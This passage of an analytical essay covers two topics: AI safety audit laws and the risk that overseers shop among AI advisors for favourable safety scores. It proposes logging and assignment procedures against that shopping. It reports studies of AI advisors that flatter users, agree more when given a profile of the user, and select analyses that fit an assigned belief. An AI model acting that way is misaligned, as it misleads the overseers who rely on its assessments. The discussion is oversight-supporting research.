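| FRONTIER Act (federal) | In a House committee in early September 2026 | The developer; the largest must use a licensed verifier | The developer may pay its auditor, but not according to the result; the bill has no similar rule for verifiers |
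| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | Signed in July 2026; yearly audits from 2028 | The developer | Presumably the developer, which must retain the auditor |
| California SB 813 | Signed in September 2026; state criteria due by 2028 | The developer, if it wants an assessment | The developer may pay market rates, but not according to the result |
| Connecticut pilot | Signed in May 2026; begins in July 2027 | The state approves up to five verifiers; companies would typically choose among them | Typically the company |

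Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers. New York nearly required them earlier, but Cooley reports that the amended version of its law dropped the yearly audit. In April, Virginia passed a law on verification organizations, which Weil says instructs a state commission to study the idea. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026) lists the law as in effect from July 1.

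California's governor signed a revised version of SB 813 on September 9, after Weil wrote in July that the bill had failed. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require anyone to hire a verifier. It also lacks the shield from lawsuits that Weil criticized, since a court may treat an audit as relevant evidence but not as conclusive. Verifiers must report changes in their funding each year, but developers need not disclose which verifiers they approached. A companion law creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive.

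Connecticut's legislature likewise removed a safe harbor program from its bill and added the verification pilot, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026). Fathom calls the pilot voluntary. The law also requires an evaluation of the pilot, so the state could assign verifiers at random to half the participants and let the rest choose. The comparison could offer new evidence on whether the same verifier is more lenient with companies that picked it, though five verifiers and a few volunteers would be too few to settle the question.

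The federal bill, which goes furthest, went to committee on July 23 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In August, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the committee to take up the bill in September and add language on containing models, which is a separate issue from who chooses the verifier.

The FRONTIER Act would create two kinds of review. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether it followed its own safety framework. One with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework and safeguards were adequate. The second review matters more for safety, because a developer could pass the first by following a weak framework.

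The verifier's findings are also harder to suppress, because it must report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. Officials can demand an extra assessment to reproduce an earlier finding. This resembles a back-check, although the bill does not require a different verifier to do it. A verifier can lose its license if models it approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had warned of the problem and recommended an adequate fix.

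But the bill's section on verification sets no minimum term for the verifier and does not require a developer to disclose which other verifiers it approached. It also makes licensed verifiers immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by willful misconduct. In the earlier audit example, only the risk of a lawsuit deterred a firm with no other clients from keeping quiet, and immunity would remove that risk. The immunity may be necessary to attract verifiers, since one catastrophe could bankrupt any of them, but it leaves the loss of their license and reputation as the main deterrents.

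Weil believes Congress could amend the bill to include his insurance model. The amendment would also have to change the immunity, or an insurer acting as a licensed verifier might escape the losses that are supposed to keep it honest.

### Where the comparison with ratings fails

Brundage and colleagues identify growing the supply of qualified auditors as one of the main challenges. A shortage gives developers fewer auditors to choose from. But there are also few leading developers, so each can provide a large share of an auditor's income, as the big banks did for rating agencies in structured finance.

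Evaluators may also make the same mistakes. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still very hard to build AI evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. If all evaluators use the same faulty test, changing who selects them will not help. Researchers could eventually compare credit ratings with thousands of downgrades and defaults. AI catastrophes will probably be too rare to show which evaluators were lenient, so a regulator would need to judge them using repeated tests and close calls.

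Moody's and S&P can rate a public company's bonds without its permission, but an outside evaluator can't examine an unreleased AI model unless the developer allows it. A developer that dislikes strict evaluators can therefore give one too little time or information to find anything, instead of looking for a lenient one. Assigning evaluators by lottery would not prevent this. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses the problem by requiring developers to give verifiers the access they reasonably need, and requiring verifiers to report any material limits on that access.

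Investors who distrust a rating can demand a higher yield or refuse to buy the bond, and buyers of private ratings priced in much of the risk. Someone harmed by a cyberattack from another company's AI system has no such choice. Disclosure protects fewer of the people at risk than it does in the bond market, so a regulator has to act on bad reports on their behalf. Under the federal bill, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use.

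## When an overseer can choose among AI advisors

An overseer who asks AI models for advice can get a second opinion in seconds, often without anyone else knowing, whereas a developer that wants one from an outside safety evaluator has to arrange another contract. The overseer may be a regulator deciding whether to allow a product or a manager at the company that built it. Either can keep asking until a model gives the answer they want.

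### Five ways to shop

Suppose a company has built an AI system that answers patients' questions about their medicines. In 2,000 test conversations, the system gave dangerous advice 12 times. Company policy requires an AI advisor to read the test results and score the safety case out of 100. A safety committee will approve the release if the score is at least 70. The release manager, whose bonus depends on the launch, asks a model and gets a score of 60. She then has several options:

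- She can pick a different model, perhaps one that has been generous before.
- She can ask the same model again, since most models give somewhat different answers each time.
- She can reword the question, and ask whether the system is safer than searching the web instead of whether it is safe for patients.
- She can change the instructions, and tell the model to answer as a practical reviewer who knows that no product is perfect.
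- She can send the committee only the answer she likes.

The first four have honest uses. For example, the first model may know little about medicine, or the original question may have been unclear. The manager may not realize that she is shopping, because people have less reason to look for mistakes in an answer that pleases them. But the committee relies on the score, and if it sees only one report with a score of 73, it can't tell whether that was the first answer or the fortieth.

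### When advisors make the same mistakes

As with rating agencies, choosing the AI advisor with the highest score inflates the result less when the advisors' errors are correlated. If the errors have standard deviation σ and correlation *c*, the part that all the advisors share has variance *c*σ² and shifts every score equally. Only each advisor's own part, with variance (1 − *c*)σ², affects which score is highest, so the correlation multiplies the inflation by √(1 − *c*), which is one half when *c* is 0.75.

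Suppose the safety case deserves a score of 62 and the advisors' errors have a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of five independent scores would average 73.6, which is 11.6 points too high and enough for release. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the best of five would average 67.8, which is 5.8 points too high but not enough for release. But the manager could ask for more scores, and the best of about 60 with the same correlation would again average 73.6.

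The same correlation makes agreement among models weaker evidence. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. For *k* judges with average correlation *c*, the number of independent votes they are worth is

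*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *c*).

For nine judges this comes to 9 ÷ 4.13, or about 2.2 votes. Adding more similar judges can never raise the number above 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine models gave the same answer, they were right 90.9 percent of the time. If they had erred independently, unanimous answers would almost never have been wrong.

The next table shows how this would affect approvals. As in the earlier examples, half of all systems are sound, and each advisor misjudges 10 percent of sound systems and 10 percent of unsound ones.

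| Correlation between errors | Average excess in the best of five scores | Chance that an unsound system gets at least one approval from two advisors | Chance that a system with two approvals is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.16σ | 19% | 99% |
| 0.39 | 0.91σ | 15% | 95% |
| 0.75 | 0.58σ | 12% | 92% |
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 90% |

A system with one approval is already 90 percent likely to be sound. At a correlation of 0.75, a second approval adds only two percentage points. A manager who truthfully reports that two models agreed may therefore give the committee more confidence than it should have.

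Kohli's figure comes from judgments about sentences, and the correlation could differ for safety assessments. It may also rise as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 2,485 pairs of models and found that when both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. The rate was higher for more accurate models and slightly higher for pairs from the same company. Better models would then leave less room for shopping, but an overseer would also learn less from asking several of them.

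### How much the choice of model and wording matters

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how far these choices can change a conclusion. They took 37 tasks from published social science studies in which people had labeled texts, for example by political stance. They had 18 language models do the labeling instead, with at least five versions of the instructions for each task, and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses.

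Where the human labels showed no significant difference between two groups of texts, at least one combination of model and wording produced a significant difference 94.4 percent of the time. Where there was a real difference, some combination hid it in 98.1 percent of cases and reversed its direction in 68.3 percent. If a model labels each test conversation as harmful or harmless, the release manager could exploit this by choosing a model and wording that make a new version of the system appear safer than the old one.

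These figures measure what a determined shopper could find. Part of the problem is ordinary error, since even without shopping the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31 percent of the time. Limiting the choice to the seven best models reduced the rate from 94.4 percent to 69.7 percent. Each of those seven wrongly found a difference in 26 to 30 percent of cases. If their errors had been independent, a shopper with at least 35 combinations to choose from would have found a false result almost every time. The best models must therefore have made many of their mistakes on the same hypotheses, which limited the shopping as the formula predicts.

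AI agents that carry out a whole analysis give the shopper more to choose from. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran almost 5,000 analyses of three datasets with different models and instructions. The instructions ranged from calling the hypothesis implausible to telling the agent to look hard for support. Between those extremes, the share of analyses that supported the hypothesis rose by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Changing only whether the instructions called the hypothesis plausible or implausible made a modest difference. A separate AI auditor rejected 57 percent of the analyses with the most aggressive instructions and 23 percent of those with neutral ones, but the instructions still shifted the results among the analyses it passed.

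In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) found that a stated belief could be enough to change the results an AI agent reported. They gave agents opposing beliefs on four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and told them all to analyze the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 statistical models and reported one. On immigration, the gap between the two sides' results was 72 percent as large as the gap between the results of human researchers with opposing views who had analyzed the same data.

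The agents' first results were nearly identical, but the gap grew as they searched and again when they chose what to report. Belief may have mattered more here than in Bertran and colleagues' study because the agents had to try so many models. An overseer who mentions her opinion once may therefore prompt a search through 100 analyses, though her record will show only one consultation.

Reviewers had trouble spotting the problem. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86 percent of the 160 reports. Human experts checked a sample of 40, and most of them found no major error in 31. Each analysis was defensible by itself, and the bias came from choosing among them. A run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so 60 runs would cost about $100.

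### Do people prefer advisors that agree?

An AI advisor may also cater to its user, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. The advisor's developer wants users to come back, although the model itself has no fee to lose.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. In one experiment, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI. Those who got an agreeable version were more convinced that they had been right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers 9 percent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

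This suggests that overseers would drift towards agreeable advisors, but later evidence is less clear. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had about 1,500 people make decisions on 30 kinds of problem, from investing to sharing money. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62 percent of the considerations it raised favored the choice the user was already leaning towards. It still brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, probably because its answers also contained useful information. When the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic, people found it less useful and were, if anything, less inclined to choose it again.

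Cheng and colleagues compared a typical level of agreement with a lower one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with a higher one. People may like the level they already get and want neither less nor more. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested both directions and found this pattern. A model instructed to put accuracy first kept to the truth under pressure 82 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the ordinary version, but users found it less respectful and less satisfying, and trusted it less. Users rated versions designed to flatter no higher than the ordinary one.

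In these experiments, the researchers decided which AI each person used. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, instead let 121 people choose among three AI advisors on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday party or prepare for work. One advisor recommended what the person's values seemed to favor and argued from those values. Another recommended the same thing for other reasons. The third argued from the person's values but recommended the opposite. People chose the third most often, in 40 percent of cases, which is not what we would expect if they were looking for agreement.

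That preference disappeared when participants picked advisors for new tasks, such as drafting a message or acting for them. The advisor that matched both their values and their likely decision gained 12.9 percentage points relative to the third advisor. Park and colleagues inferred participants' favored decisions from a questionnaire about values, so some may have preferred the other option.

The participants in these studies did not have to convince a committee. Someone with a personal dilemma has reason to want a different view, much like Rietberg's patient who sees a second doctor, whereas the release manager already has a view and needs support that others will accept. No published experiment seems to have tested how people in her position choose an AI advisor, so the case for expecting them to shop for opinions rests mainly on evidence from audits and ratings.

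### Where the agreement comes from

Developers often train models on people's choices between pairs of answers. They first build a scoring system from those choices, then adjust the model to score well. If people tend to choose the answer that agrees with them, this training could teach a model to agree. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved that the training increases agreement with users' false beliefs if answers that agree with those beliefs are overrepresented among the highest-scoring ones. The same thing can happen without further training, when a model drafts several answers and a scoring system picks the best. The advisor's answer has then already been selected before the overseer sees it.

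Recent measurements suggest that training on preferences increases sycophancy less than many researchers had assumed. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Training on preferences increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of the sycophancy was already present after the earlier stages, in which a model learns from ordinary text and then from example answers.

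Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked at people's choices between answers in three large collections. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The gap was often largest where the user was right.

Measurement also accounts for some of the disagreement. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that a model may change its answer because the user's claim strongly influences it or because it was never confident in the answer. Later training mostly affects the model's confidence. So an overseer can't assume that a model is free of sycophancy just because its developer didn't train it on approval.

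Information about the user can also make a model too agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, adding a user profile just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. An assistant with months of the manager's enthusiasm for the launch stored in its memory is therefore a poor choice of advisor.

Correlation between advisors' scores does not protect against this kind of bias, because every advisor may be biased in the same direction. Suppose mentioning the planned launch raises every model's score by five points. With a correlation of 0.75, the highest of five scores then averages 72.8 instead of 67.8, and the system passes.

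### Free choice and the power to stop

A fixed term protects an auditor from dismissal, but an AI advisor should not have that protection. The advisor may have a hidden fault, or someone may have tampered with it, and an overseer who could consult only that advisor might never notice. If she can also ask a model from another developer, she has a chance to catch the problem, and if she can shut the first one down, she can limit the damage.

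An overseer who is free to replace her AI advisor can also discard one whose advice is correct but unwelcome. A rule against replacing advisors would prevent some opinion shopping, but it would also make her dependent on whichever AI she had, and on whoever chose it. That dependence is riskier than dependence on an auditor, because one model may advise thousands of overseers and mislead them all in the same way.

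An overseer can keep control over her AI advisors without being able to shop for opinions if she does not also control the record of their answers. She can stop, correct or replace any advisor at any time without asking permission, and consult as many others as she likes. But the earlier answers stay in the record, someone else assigns the replacement, and the committee sees what both advisors concluded, so she cannot turn a refusal into an approval by shutting down the advisor that refused.

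The overseer must also be free to reject the advice, or the advisor would in effect be making the decision. If she recommends release despite a low score, she should report the score and explain why, so that the committee judges her argument instead of a more convenient score. The committee needs the power to decide without any AI advice, because delay can also do harm, for example when the release fixes a security flaw.

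An overseer could still shut down advisors to get rid of unwelcome answers. If a quarter of all answers are unfavorable but three quarters of shutdowns follow an unfavorable answer, a regulator should ask why. The overseer may have good explanations, and the regulator should hear them after the shutdown, so that the overseer doesn't have to wait for permission to stop a system she distrusts.

### A procedure for overseers

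The steps below are for decisions in which someone else will rely on the advice. An overseer who is only exploring ideas doesn't need them, but if the question later comes up for a decision, her earlier conversations about it belong in the record.

1. **Fix the question first.** Before any model sees the test results, the manager writes down the question, the evidence, the instructions, the passing score and the number of answers she will collect, and the committee approves them. The step fails if she has already rehearsed the wording on several models. To check, the committee can have someone else reword the question without changing its meaning. If the score falls from 73 to 62, she may have tuned the wording.

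2. **Let someone without a stake assign the advisors.** That person draws them by lottery from a pool of models by different developers and names them only after the question is fixed. The step fails if the pool contains only lenient models or models that make the same mistakes, and step 5 should reveal both. It also fails if the assigner benefits from the release. A warning sign is that the assigned models keep giving higher scores than other qualified models give the same evidence.

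3. **Log every consultation automatically.** The log should include abandoned conversations, the full instructions, anything the model knew about the user, and the analyses that an agent tried but did not report. The manager can evade it by using a personal account. An unusually favorable answer is the best clue, and the committee can look for one by repeating the consultation many times.

4. **Show the reviewers every answer.** The step fails if the manager buries one serious objection under 40 approvals. The committee should therefore get the range of scores and the least favorable answer in full, and it should give most weight to the assigned advisors. Before voting, each member should write down the strongest argument against release. If members can't, they have probably not read the answers.

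5. **Back-check the advisors on questions with known answers.** These can be past products whose flaws came to light later, or invented cases with flaws planted in them. Some should come in pairs that differ only in whether the user seems to want approval, since a gap between the two scores measures catering. The step fails if a model learned the cases in training or can tell that it is being tested. A model that does much better on published cases than on new ones may have learned the answers. Detecting that a model behaves differently in tests is harder, so the committee should also compare its past advice with what later happened.

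Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a stricter version of the first two steps. Researchers publicly register their question and instructions, then use the first suitable model that any of the named developers releases afterwards, so they cannot tune the wording to that model before registering. In two tests with known answers, 73.9 and 72.7 percent of the setups that produced a false result on one model did not produce one on the next. In a further, preregistered test, the same was true of six of seven such setups.

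A company often can't wait for a new model. It would get some of the same protection by keeping the assigned model's identity secret until the manager has finalized the question, though the manager could still look for wording that gets the answer they want from most models in the pool.

An analyst can use the repeated consultations in step 3 to estimate what Miao and colleagues call the *m*-value, the chance that another reasonable analysis would produce a result at least as extreme as the reported one. Suppose the analyst asks the pool the release question 100 times, with small neutral changes in wording, and only three answers score 73 or higher. The reported score of 73 then has an *m*-value of about 0.03.

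One such result is weak evidence of selection, since 5 percent of reports would fall in the most extreme 5 percent even without it. A pattern across many decisions is stronger evidence. In the study of human immigration researchers, 13.5 percent of the reported analyses fell in the most extreme 5 percent. The measure will miss a bias that all the models share, because the repeated answers will have it too.

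Back-checks need enough cases to be useful. An advisor that wrongly approves 10 percent of unsafe systems has a 12 percent chance of judging 20 unsafe cases without a mistake, so a perfect score on 20 is weak evidence that the advisor is reliable. With 50 cases, the chance falls to 0.5 percent.

In the medicine example, suppose three assigned models score the safety case at 58, 63 and 66. The manager points out that the first model misread a dosage table. She may correct the error and ask again, and the committee sees both answers and the correction. If that model's score rises to 64, the release still fails.

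She may also fix the system so that it refuses to give doses, then run new tests and resubmit it. That isn't shopping, because the advisors would be judging a different system. The committee should check that the change is real by asking the same models, with the same instructions, to score the old and new versions without knowing which is which.
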